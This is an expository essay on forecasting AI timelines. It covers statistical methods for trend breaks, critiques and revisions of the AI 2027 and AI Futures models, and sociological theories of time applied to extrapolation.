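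### How much old data to keep

Once a forecaster accepts that the growth rate has changed, keeping some data from before the break can give a better estimate of the new rate than discarding all of it, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Old data bias the estimate towards the old rate, but they also make it less noisy, and if the break is small, the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

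Suppose there are n₁ yearly growth figures from before the break and n₂ from after it. The true rate changed by d, and each figure varies around the true rate with standard deviation K. If the forecaster averages all the figures, the expected squared error of the estimated rate is

d² · (n₁ / (n₁ + n₂))² + K² / (n₁ + n₂)

compared with K²/n₂ for the new figures alone. Using everything is better when

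d < K · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For METR's time horizon, a change in doubling time from 207 to 89 days raises growth from 1.8 to 4.1 doublings a year, so d is 2.3. Suppose a forecaster has five years of data from before 2024 and two from after, and K is three quarters of the old growth rate, the ratio Farmer and Lafond found for the costs of technologies. The right-hand side is then 1.1, and the forecaster should rely on the new data alone. If the doubling time had changed only from 207 to 180 days, d would be 0.3, and all seven years would give the better estimate.

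Old data are also more useful if the series became noisier at the break. If K rose in proportion to the growth rate, an estimate from the two recent years would have a typical error of 2.2 doublings a year, compared with 1.8 for an estimate from all seven years. The forecaster should then keep the old data despite the large break. Nobody has measured K for time horizons, so forecasters can't use this calculation to settle which doubling time to use.

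In practice the date and size of a break are uncertain as well. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest, among other things, fitting the trend from several starting dates and averaging the forecasts, which they expect to work best when breaks are fairly small. Averaging the growth rates for the three doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1 (196, 131 and 89 days) gives 2.9 doublings a year, or one every 125 days. Pesaran and Timmermann also recommend at least two or three observations for each parameter. A straight line has two parameters and so needs at least four to six, which means the seven models behind Kwa and colleagues' trend for 2024 and 2025 were only just enough.

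### When people change their behaviour

Averages and relations often shift because people start acting differently. The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known statement of this, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that permanent inflation would keep unemployment permanently low. Lucas objected that people base decisions on what they expect, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

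One of his examples is consumer spending. Following Milton Friedman, he assumes that people spend a share k of the income they expect to last and ignore temporary gains and losses. An economist who relates spending to current income will then find a slope of

k · V_L / (V_L + V_T)

where V_L is the variance of lasting income and V_T that of temporary income. If k is 0.9 and V_L is four times V_T, the slope is 0.72. If the government introduces irregular one-off payments that make V_T as large as V_L, the slope falls to 0.45, although nobody's tastes have changed. An economist who used the old slope to predict the effect of the payments would greatly overestimate it.

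The relation between training compute and AI ability also depends on developers' decisions. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a forecaster who applied the old relation after the shift to reinforcement learning would have expected GPT-5 to be worse.

Lucas also noticed that the forecasters of his day didn't treat their equations as stable. They ignored data from before 1947 and adjusted the constant in an equation whenever its recent errors ran in one direction. This helped them forecast better than their published models did. He thought their practice made sense if the parameters of the economy follow a random walk. In that case, short-term forecasts can be accurate, but uncertainty grows without limit as forecasts extend further ahead. A good record over one or two years is therefore little evidence that a method works over ten.

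He didn't attribute all of this drift to changes in behaviour. In a footnote, he said that a random walk is probably a good description of shifts caused by technological change, and Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts suggest the same.

### Several growth rates at once

A Bayesian forecaster assigns a probability to each of several possible growth rates, rather than choosing a single new one, and updates these probabilities as results arrive. Using Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the odds of one rate against another by how many times more likely the result is under the first rate than under the second.

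Take even odds on doubling times of 207 and 89 days. After 180 days, the slow regime predicts 0.87 doublings and the fast one 2.02. Suppose the forecaster observes x doublings with a standard error s. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the odds on the fast regime are

exp( ((x − 0.87)² − (x − 2.02)²) / (2s²) )

With x at 1.5 and s at 0.5, this is about 1.28, so the probability of the fast regime rises only from 50% to 56%. The rise is small because 1.5, though well above the slow trend, is almost halfway between the two predictions. An observation of 2.0 would have raised the probability to 93%, and one of 0.9 would have lowered it to 7%.

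Waiting makes it easier to tell which prediction is right. If the same pace continues for another 180 days, the total will be 3.0 doublings. The gap between the two predictions will have doubled while the measurement error stays the same, and the probability of the fast regime will reach 73%.

The updated probabilities also depend on which regimes the forecaster considers. If a third regime with a doubling time of 131 days is added and all three start with equal probability, then after the first observation of 1.5 doublings the new regime has a probability of 48%, the fast one 29% and the slow one 23%. A forecaster who considered only the fast and slow regimes would have split all the probability between two rates that fit the observation less well.

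So far we have treated the regime as unknown but permanent. If it can change, a forecaster's confidence about which regime holds has to fade between observations. After years of slow growth, a forecaster who ignores this might give the fast regime a probability of 0.1%. Observing 2.0 doublings in 180 days would then raise that probability only to about 1.3%. If the forecaster had allowed for a recent switch and started from 10%, the same observation would raise it to 59%.

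A chance of switching also widens the forecast. Suppose the doubling time is 131 days in the first year, and each later year begins with a 20% chance of a switch, with the other two regimes equally likely. If no switch occurs, the time horizon will grow about 330-fold in three years, but the probability of that is only 64%. The time horizon has a 17% chance of growing 160-fold or less and a 17% chance of growing 800-fold or more. The extremes are about 80-fold and 2,000-fold. Over ten years, the chance that no switch occurs is only 13%.

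The 20% is a guess, though Lindy's law gives some idea of the range. It implies about a 12% chance that a trend that began in 2019 will end within a year, and a 33% chance for one that began in 2024. Pesaran and Timmermann assume in their main analysis that no break occurs during the forecast period. They write that without this assumption, the best forecast has to consider which new parameters a break could bring.

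### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group also published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of the model's two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months, and extended that trend to the threshold for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters, put the threshold at ten years of human work, and a colleague put it at a month and a half. They gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

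A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique that concentrated on the faster curve. If the first doubling takes a time D and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

D · (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

No matter how large n is, this never exceeds D/α, which here is 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, though the median was 2035. Solved for the horizon, the formula becomes

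h(t) = h₀ · (1 − αt/D)^(−6.6)

which belongs to the same family as von Foerster's population curve.

The choice of threshold has little effect on the forecast date with a curve like this. The two forecasters' thresholds differed by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. That difference puts their dates 28 months apart on the exponential, but less than 8 months apart on the faster curve.

Titotal argued that the forecasters had little evidence for their particular form of accelerating growth, not that such growth was impossible. They had fixed α at 10% with no uncertainty, although the result depended heavily on it. The recent speed-up in METR's data fits many accelerating curves. One of the forecasters' arguments, that developers now release models sooner after training them, implied slower underlying growth, if anything. Titotal also thought the forecasters should have estimated the long-run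 growth rate instead of the current one, because the recent speed-up might be temporary.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors. He disagreed with titotal about method but accepted several criticisms. He agreed to remove the argument about release dates, and his updated model treated α as uncertain. In July 2025 he moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers.

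Some defenders replied that the scenario's authors had never derived their views from the model and had used it only to check that those views weren't absurd. A model with so many adjustable parameters is a weak check, because it can be made to fit almost any view.

The group still uses an accelerating curve by default. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must become infinite. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disagrees, because a superhuman system only needs a horizon longer than any task a person could finish in a lifetime. That seems right, but we can't infer from a finite target whether the doublings get easier on the way there.

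Later evidence supports each side on a different point. The starting doubling time of 4.5 months has held up, since Time Horizon 1.1 gives 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023. Titotal's worry that the speed-up would be temporary hasn't yet come true. But a steady exponential at the faster rate also fits these results, so they don't support the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time.

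### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding in about 2032, roughly three to five years later than the old model did. No trend had failed in the meantime. The forecast changed mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The group writes that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

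About three months later, the forecasts moved partly back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep. The update switched to Time Horizon 1.1 and added new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and reported somewhat more confidence in them.

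These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. In December, Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. Moving the median by two years doesn't mean the earlier forecast failed, since both medians lie well inside that range.

Other forecasts have mostly moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median survey date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. They caution that the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so surveys can be reliably compared only if the wording stays the same. They also report that estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus for two defined levels of AGI have dropped from about 50 years away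 to about five.

A forecaster can also keep a model and update only its inputs. Researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer figures gives median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Rates, thresholds and conditions

Kokotajlo's April revision combined a faster rate with a lower threshold, and a plain exponential shows roughly how much each contributes. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was perhaps 2.4 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Three working years are 11.3 doublings away from that, which would take 62 months at the old rate and 45 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one year removes another 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months. The faster rate therefore accounts for 17 of the 23 months saved. (Kokotajlo's median moved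 by only about 18 months, because his model doesn't follow a plain exponential.)

The two changes need different evidence. The next few time horizons can show whether the doubling time is four months, but not whether a company could replace its programmers with an AI that has a one-year horizon, which is a judgement about what the measure means in practice. Opus 4.6's score supported the faster rate, and Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold because the model impressed him. Using one model for both changes isn't necessarily double counting, but readers can check only if the forecaster reports the changes separately, as Kokotajlo did. Part of the faster rate came from METR's new set of tasks rather than from faster progress.

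A forecast can also change because its conditions change. Many AI timelines assume, often without saying so, that nobody deliberately restricts development. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2030 without restrictions and 20% with them, and thinks there is a 25% chance of restrictions. The overall probability is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

Someone who publishes 60% and someone who publishes 50% may therefore hold the same beliefs. If governments or laboratories do pause development, a missed date is little evidence against the 60% forecast. The forecaster has to define the condition beforehand, for instance as no pause of more than six months at a leading developer, so that it can't be used to excuse any miss. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made their condition explicit by tying their projections to OpenAI's spending plan.

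Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies. A government that knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether its decisions could change that chance. The Lucas critique applies directly to these forecasts, because trends measured while companies were racing each other may be a poor guide to how fast AI would improve under a policy that stopped the race.

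### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

After a forecast misses, it is easy to find reasons why it was nearly right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, makes this harder by proposing in advance what would count as a miss. Anthropic had said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. The essay would count this prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to automate AI research, other scientific work that people can do remotely, or most remote office jobs.

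To avoid waiting until then, the essay works backwards to earlier checkpoints by compressing the schedule of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. By March 2026, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person a day, by June at those that take two weeks, and by September at those that take many months. Research engineering would be fully automated by December. The essay halves METR's 50% horizons as a rough conversion to a company's own engineering work, which reduces Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 6, not far short of the March checkpoint. But in September OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks they completed, so on this evidence AI was far from the September checkpoint.

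For comparison, the essay extends METR's trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. The longest horizon on METR's chart was already about 17 hours in April, though measurements that high are unreliable. So the trend forecast was probably too slow, unlike the schedule based on Anthropic's prediction, which was too fast.

A forecaster can also work out beforehand how much a miss should matter. The essay interprets Anthropic's statement as a roughly 50% chance that powerful AI will arrive by the stated date, and puts the chance at 6% itself. Someone who starts out thinking the two views are equally likely to be right should give the sceptical view a 65% probability if the date passes without powerful AI, and the optimistic view 89% if powerful AI arrives by then. The essay acknowledges that a missed 50% forecast is weak evidence by itself, which is why the checkpoints are useful.

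Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reconsidering long timelines, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic put the share of research led by Claude at 26% in August 2026, though its definition differs slightly. Both triggers would only bring the expected date closer, so a forecaster with a short timeline needs other triggers that would push it back.

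A forecaster could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to set a rule in advance for when to conclude that growth has slowed. The best score was 166 in September 2026. If it keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will reach 180 in September 2027, but at the pace from before April 2024 it will reach only about 174. The rule could be to conclude that growth has slowed if the score is below 177 at that point. If release dates and measurement error typically move the best score by 2 points, this rule will give a false alarm about 8% of the time and miss a real return to the old pace equally often. A similar rule applied after six months would be wrong 24% of the time, so a quiet summer like that of 2026 shouldn't trigger a revision. The rule should also specify which version of the index to use, because a new version can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. For example, METR's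 switch to Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%.

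## Sociological theories of time and the use of past experience

A statistical test can show that a trend has changed, but it can't explain why the past is a good guide in some periods and a poor one in others. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have studied that question since the 1970s, mostly in relation to politics, work and family life. Of the main theorists, only Zoltán Boldizsár Simon applies his theory to AI. The theories of Reinhart Koselleck, Hermann Lübbe, Hartmut Rosa, William Sewell and Andrew Abbott can be applied to AI timelines only by inference.

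### Experience and expectation

In *Futures Past*, the German historian Koselleck distinguishes the "space of experience" from the "horizon of expectation". The space of experience is the past as people hold it in the present, including what they have learned from earlier generations. The horizon of expectation is the future as they hold it in the present, including their hopes, fears and calculations. Koselleck explains the word "horizon" with a Soviet joke in which Khrushchev announces that communism is already visible on the horizon, and a listener looks the word up and finds that it means an apparent line that retreats as one approaches it.

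For most of European history, people expected the future to be close to what they had already experienced. Two hundred years ago, peasants made up as much as 80% of the population in many parts of Europe, and they expected roughly the life their parents had led. New techniques spread too slowly to change that expectation. Forecasters reasoned in the same way. Machiavelli advised anyone who wanted to foretell the future to look at the past, because things on earth always resemble what came before. When Hume asked where the British form of government was heading, he chose between absolute monarchy and a republic, both from a list of constitutions that went back to Aristotle.

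Koselleck argues that people's expectations moved away from their past experience in the modern period, decisively in the late eighteenth century. After the French Revolution and a long run of inventions, people came to expect a future unlike the past, and better. Kant didn't count merely predicting a repetition of past events as forecasting.

Koselleck thinks experience is still useful, since a forecast gets its probability from past conditions. He thinks people go wrong if they derive all their expectations from experience, but also if they ignore it. The French statesman Turgot urged reforms on Louis XVI to save him from the fate of Charles I of England, who had been executed more than a century earlier. Louis didn't listen, and the revolutionaries executed him too. In later essays, Koselleck looked for recurring structures of this kind in history. According to *Introduction for Sediments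 of Time*, people could use them to anticipate what future stories are likely to revolve around, without claiming to know how the stories end.

Extrapolation combines the old way of forecasting with the modern kind of expectation. Like Machiavelli, the forecaster assumes that the future will resemble the past, but applies that assumption to a growth rate and so predicts a level that nobody has experienced. Koselleck writes that the idea of progress gave the horizon of expectation a "coefficient of change", and a doubling time expresses such a coefficient as a number.

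How far a forecast goes beyond experience depends on the scale. METR's time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 14.4 doublings. Reaching a horizon of one working month would take another 3.8 doublings, so on a logarithmic scale the forecast extends past experience by only about a quarter. In hours, the target is almost 14 times the longest horizon in that record. The logarithmic comparison is more useful for judging whether the trend will continue, but the comparison in hours better reflects how little anyone knows about working with such a system.

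Expectations can also become so detached from experience that experience no longer corrects them. Koselleck's example is Christian prophecy of the end of the world. When a prophecy failed, believers took the error as a sign that the next one was more likely to be right. A forecaster who postpones the predicted date of AGI after every miss, and never lowers the probability or questions the method, reasons in much the same way.

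### The contraction of the present

Koselleck describes how expectations separated from experience. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe supplied a concept for measuring how long experience stays useful, which Koselleck doesn't offer, and the sociologist Rosa (2013) builds on it in *What Is Social Acceleration?*. They define the present as the period during which experience and expectation still match, so that people can use what they have learned to decide what to do. If a craftsman's training serves him for forty years but later craftsmen have to retrain every ten, the present has contracted from forty years to ten in this respect.

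Rosa calls this the acceleration of social change, and he distinguishes it from technical acceleration and from a faster pace of life. In technical acceleration, people deliberately speed up goal-directed processes such as transport, communication or production. He cites an estimate that data processing became about a million times faster in the twentieth century, an average increase of 15% a year. When the pace of life gets faster, people fit more actions or experiences into a day.

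These kinds of acceleration don't follow from each other. If machines get faster and people do the same amount with them, people should have more free time. The time an activity takes is

time = quantity / speed

so if people travel three times as far at twice the speed, they spend half as much time again on the road. Household appliances show how poorly technical progress predicts its effect on daily life. In a large American survey from 1975, people who owned washing machines spent four minutes more at home each day than people without them, and vacuum cleaners saved their owners only a minute.

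Growth in computing power is a form of technical acceleration. Rosa states that faster processors have no bearing on social change if people's habits and relationships stay the same. The contraction of the present is therefore a claim about how long skills, rules and plans remain valid, not about how long a measured series will keep its growth rate.

### Lived expectations and measured series

A forecaster can object that these theories have nothing to do with extrapolation. Koselleck and Rosa describe what people expect and how long their habits stay useful, whereas METR's time horizon is a measurement. That horizon can double every few months even if nobody can predict the effect on jobs, schools or courts. Telecommunications improved without a large jump from 1840 to 2015, but no one in 1840 could have predicted from the telegraph's performance that people would use such lines for shopping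 and courtship.

The objection is right about forecasts of the series itself, because evidence that life has become harder to predict is not evidence that METR's trend is about to change.

But many AI timelines have social targets, such as AGI or the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, which depend on how companies organise work. Companies may have reorganised it long before the forecast date. The inputs to AI progress also depend on society. Lenders judge data centres by their experience with earlier loans, and if that experience goes out of date, so does any extrapolation of compute that assumes they will keep lending. The objection is therefore much stronger for a forecast of next year's time horizon than for a forecast of AGI in 2040.

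### Data that would show experience expiring faster

Rosa concedes that sociologists have no agreed measure of social change, which leaves the claim that it is accelerating without a firm basis. He repeats some popular figures on how long new media took to reach 50 million people: 38 years for radio, 13 for television and barely 4 for the internet. These figures are weak evidence, partly because 50 million people were about 2.3% of the world's population in the mid-1930s but less than 1% in the late 1990s, so the internet had to reach a smaller share of people. The starting date matters even more, since counting from the first connection of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, in 1969 gives more than 25 years. Even quick adoption of a new medium doesn't show that people's older knowledge has stopped being useful.

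French political history includes a clear case of the present expanding. Koselleck quotes the French poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine, who wrote in 1851 that he had lived under eight systems of rule since 1790, or a new one about every seven and a half years. France's current constitution, which dates from 1958, has lasted longer than that entire period. Rosa's theory allows for this, because he accepts that the present can contract in one area of society while it expands in another. But this claim can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand in which areas the present should contract and in which it should expand.

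Hindcasts offer a better test. A researcher could fix a forecasting rule and a tolerable error, apply the rule at many past dates, and record how long each forecast stayed within the tolerance. If experience is losing validity faster, forecasts that start in 2000 should fail sooner than forecasts that start in 1960. In Farmer and Lafond's error formula, this would appear as a rise in K, the size of the yearly shocks. If K doubled, a forecast from a trend fitted to seven yearly changes would go as far wrong in 2.6 years as it used to in seven. Checking for such a rise would require estimates of K for the same kinds of series in successive decades. For habits and institutions, researchers could instead measure how long professional qualifications, technical regulations or business plans last before they need replacing.

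Faster progress can make it harder to predict what AI will be able to do in a given year without making it harder to predict when AI will reach a given capability. Suppose that AI progress doubles in speed and that K doubles with it, as Farmer and Lafond's results suggest. A forecast of AI capability in 2030 then has twice the error on a logarithmic scale, so past experience becomes less useful to anyone planning for 2030, as Lübbe and Rosa would expect. But the error in a predicted date is the error in level divided by the growth rate, which has also doubled. For a forecast the same number of years ahead, the date is therefore no less accurate than before. The present could contract for employers and governments even if AI timelines stay as accurate as they were.

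### Change without a precedent

Simon (2018) goes further than Koselleck and Rosa. In *History Begins in the Future*, he describes an "unprecedented change" as the appearance of something that could not have developed from any past condition. He contrasts this with the Enlightenment view of history as the development of a single subject, humanity, which passes through stages but remains itself throughout. His best example of an unprecedented change is the technological singularity, the postulated point at which machines become better than people at designing more intelligent machines. He doesn't think a story about human development can make sense of a world run by nonhuman beings.

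Simon's *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* describes how people in Western societies now imagine the future, using evidence such as the films *Her* and *Ex Machina* and a much-discussed tweet by Elon Musk about the dangers of AI. Simon says that his argument doesn't depend on whether the singularity ever happens. If his theory were a prediction, it would rule out extrapolation beyond the singularity, because all the evidence would come from before it. The theory may help explain why many people distrust trend lines about AI, but it doesn't show that their distrust is justified.

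Forecasters also tend to reach the singularity by extending a trend. The AI Futures Project extrapolates an accelerating curve from time horizons METR has already measured, and the curve reaches an infinite horizon at a specific date. Von Foerster calculated his date from 24 population estimates. An event dated this way is connected to past experience at least through the growth that leads up to it. A forecaster can, without contradiction, use the trend to estimate when AI will do most AI research but refuse to use it for the years after that, when the researchers behind the trend will no longer be people.

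Simon objects to historians who make new things seem familiar by finding ancestors for them, for instance by presenting medieval automata as early robots. He prefers the approach of Samuel Moyn's book *The Last Utopia*, which treats human rights as an invention of the 1970s rather than the latest stage of a tradition going back to ancient Greece. AI researchers also extend trends backwards in this way. Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in 2025 and used it to measure GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The early points are still good data, but researchers who already know the results can choose a measure on which past progress looks regular. The horizons of models released since March 2025 are a more demanding test of the trend, because Kwa and colleagues couldn't have known them.

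Simon wants to keep some link between an unprecedented future and the past, so he proposes seeing history as a series of unprecedented changes. A forecaster could count such changes to get a base rate, much as AI Impacts counted jumps in technology. Simon doesn't attempt a count, and his definition would make one difficult because people would have to agree on when something has no past condition at all.

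### Sewell's three kinds of time

Koselleck, Rosa and Simon describe how people in general relate to the past. In *Logics of History*, the historian and political scientist Sewell (2005) examines what social scientists assume about time in their explanations. He distinguishes teleological, experimental and eventful conceptions of time, and these also describe forecasters' assumptions quite closely.

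In a teleological explanation, events happen because of the later state they lead to. Sewell finds this kind of explanation in Immanuel Wallerstein's history of capitalism, which Wallerstein modelled on cosmology. Astronomers can calculate backwards to the big bang because the laws of physics have stayed the same. But people can understand the structures they live in and change them, so Sewell doesn't believe any early event contained the whole later history of capitalism. He also criticises Charles Tilly for comparing two neighbouring districts in western France as though the less urban one were at an earlier stage of the same development. The differences in settlement between the two districts dated from the early Middle Ages and had hardly changed since.

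In the experimental conception, researchers treat different cases as repeated trials of one experiment. Theda Skocpol compared the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions in this way, with four other cases as controls. The comparison works only if the cases are equivalent, so that it makes no difference when each one happened, and independent, so that none affects another. Sewell argues that they were neither. Industrialisation had created a large class of factory workers by 1917, and their revolt may have been necessary for the Russian Revolution, even though the French Revolution had happened without one. The Bolsheviks deliberately drew lessons from the French Revolution, and they later gave the Chinese Communists direct help. Choosing cases far apart in space and time to make them independent also makes them less alike.

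Sewell prefers the eventful conception, in which an event can change the causes at work, so a regularity from before the event may not hold after it. Newman (2024), in *Four Temporalities*, agrees with him about experimental time but defends part of what he dismisses as teleology. Newman considers tendencies and thresholds legitimate forms of explanation. A nuclear reactor's critical point would presumably qualify, because whether the reactor crosses it depends on conditions that engineers can measure now.

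A trend forecast mainly assumes experimental time. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, years are equivalent because each has the same average growth and the same typical shock. In the simplest version, the shocks are also independent. A long series has an advantage over seven revolutions and near-revolutions because researchers can check these assumptions against the data. Farmer and Lafond found that the shocks weren't independent and corrected for it. They could also check whether past years were equivalent to each other, but no one can check whether future years will be equivalent to past ones.

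Some AI forecasts are also teleological. The AI Futures Project defends its accelerating curve by arguing that the time horizon must eventually become infinite, and so infers the curve's present shape from its supposed end state. A causal argument would need evidence that doublings are already getting easier, for example because AI is doing more of the research.

In *The temporalities of capitalism*, Sewell describes a partial exception to eventful time, which otherwise seems to leave a forecaster with nothing to extrapolate. He argues that capitalism is unusually eventful on the surface, while its core processes keep repeating the same logic. AI investment may work like this. Leading companies, chips and training methods come and go, while investors keep funding larger projects in the hope of larger returns. If that cycle produces the trend in AI capabilities, the trend can survive a change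 of method, but not a long period of investor losses.

### The reasoning models of 2024

OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models in September 2024 provides a test of the assumption of experimental time. If that assumption were right, the following year should have been another trial under the same laws as the years before it.

GPT-5's smaller training run showed that past trends were not a reliable guide for anyone forecasting from training compute. In Sewell's theory, an event can change the relation between cause and effect, and one had done so here.

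Forecasters who extended the trend in time horizons did much better. Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one working month in mid-2029. At 207 days per doubling, that implies a 12-hour horizon in about May 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, about fifteen months early, or about six months early if its true horizon was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval. Farmer and Lafond's formula, if it applies to time horizons, gives a standard error of 1.2 years for a forecast two years ahead. So a forecaster who extended the old trend in March 2025 without allowing for the new methods would have made an error of about the usual size for such forecasts.

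The same change in technology therefore refuted one regularity and barely affected another. Lizka Vaintrob could count it as support for her view that developers tend to find another method when one runs out. That regularity is more durable than any law about training compute but much harder to refute, since only a long stall would be evidence against it. Forecasters who say they are extending "the trend" should specify which regularity they expect to hold.

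The sociologist Andrew Abbott argues in *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997) that a turning point joins two settled courses, an old one and a new one, so people can identify it only once the new course has lasted for some time. Until then, it might be a passing disturbance. On this view, no one in late 2024 could have known that the growth rate had changed for good. This is more than the statistical problem of telling a break from noise, because even perfect measurements would not have included the later years that make the change a turning point. If growth returns to its old rate in 2027, historians may describe the years since 2024 as a temporary surge.

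The published findings followed the order Abbott describes. Six months after the release, Kwa and colleagues still had little confidence in the faster growth they saw, and Epoch AI's finding of an acceleration rests on fifteen months of later data. The wait may be shorter when growth is fast. If a new course has settled once it has lasted a certain number of doublings, a year contains 4.1 doublings at 89 days each, compared with 1.8 at the old pace. Knowing the cause of a change also helps. A forecaster who understood in late 2024 how much more compute developers could put into reinforcement learning had good reason to expect faster progress for a while, but no good basis for saying how long it would last.

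### A century of change in a decade

The best-known picture of AI making past experience obsolete comes from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask readers to imagine all the scientific, technological, social and political change of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. On that schedule, the moon landing would have come in mid-1929, and the first atomic test would have followed the discovery of nuclear fission by eight months instead of six and a half years. In Lübbe's terms, a qualification that used to stay useful for thirty years would stay useful for three.

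In *Thinking outside the timeline*, a blog post on how people imagine time, Dahlgren notes that this picture implies an "event-driven conception of time", in which an intelligence explosion between about 2020 and 2040 compresses the rest of the timeline. She points out this assumption without rejecting the conclusion, since she also expects AI to transform the world. She connects it with a habit of dividing history into a before and an after, as communists do with the revolution and some people now do with AGI.

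An event-driven timeline isn't eventful in Sewell's sense, because the thought experiment keeps the same developments in the same order and changes only their dates. In reality, causes would speed up by different amounts. American voters elect a president every four years, so a compressed century would contain two or three presidential terms instead of 25, and children would still take eighteen years to grow up. Laws and customs that once had decades to adapt to a new technology would have to adapt to several at once, and history would take a different course. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the thought experiment partly to show how little time people would have to respond, and that concern holds even if the order of events changes.

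The compression could also happen without a single event, although Dahlgren's reading is the natural one. If the rate of progress rose by 26% every year, it would be ten times as high after ten years, and no particular year would stand out. The world would go through about 39 years' worth of progress at the original rate in those ten years, and then a century's worth in the next decade. Forecasters waiting for a sudden break would miss this, but they would see it if they checked whether the rate of progress kept rising.

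The idea is also much older than AI. Koselleck quotes the philosopher Ludwig Büchner, who remarked in 1884 that it was no longer surprising if a century's progress approached that of a thousand years in earlier times, which is the same tenfold compression. Francis Bacon had already predicted in the seventeenth century that inventions would come at shorter intervals, and Kant hoped for the same in politics. People in so many periods have felt that they were living through an acceleration that the feeling alone is weak evidence about the next decade.

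Büchner had no unit of progress, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's century has none either. A forecaster can supply one by choosing particular series in advance and multiplying their logarithmic growth rates by ten. A technology whose cost has been falling by 10% a year would then have to get 65% cheaper each year, and world output would have to grow by 34% a year instead of about 3%. METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration in the capabilities of Anthropic's AI models.

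## How expectations sustain or stop a trend

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished the "present future", which is the future as people imagine it now, from the "future present", which is the future as it actually turns out. An AI timeline describes the present future. As Esposito explains in *Can we use the open future?* (2024), a forecaster can put the chance of an event at 37%, but the event will either happen or not.

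The two futures are connected because people act on what they expect. Esposito's example is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks used statistical models that seemed to neutralise risk, so passing up a profitable deal seemed more dangerous than making it. The models covered many scenarios, but not the one that banks created by using them.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, other people see the queue and join it, and the bank fails, which makes the rumour true. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't change when astronomers predict its return.

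A simple equation shows what this can do to a trend. Let e be the growth rate that people expect, a the growth that would happen whatever they expected, and θ the strength of the effect of expectations. Actual growth is then

r = a + θ · e

For a comet, θ is zero. Suppose instead that a is 0.5 doublings a year and θ is 0.5. If everyone expects two doublings a year, growth will be 1.5. If they then expect 1.5, growth will be 1.25, and if they keep updating this way, it will eventually settle at 1. Optimism therefore speeds up growth only temporarily. The closer θ is to 1, the longer a mistaken expectation lasts.

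### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the standard example of a technological trend that continued partly because people expected it to. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue until 1975, when a chip would have about 65,000 components. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

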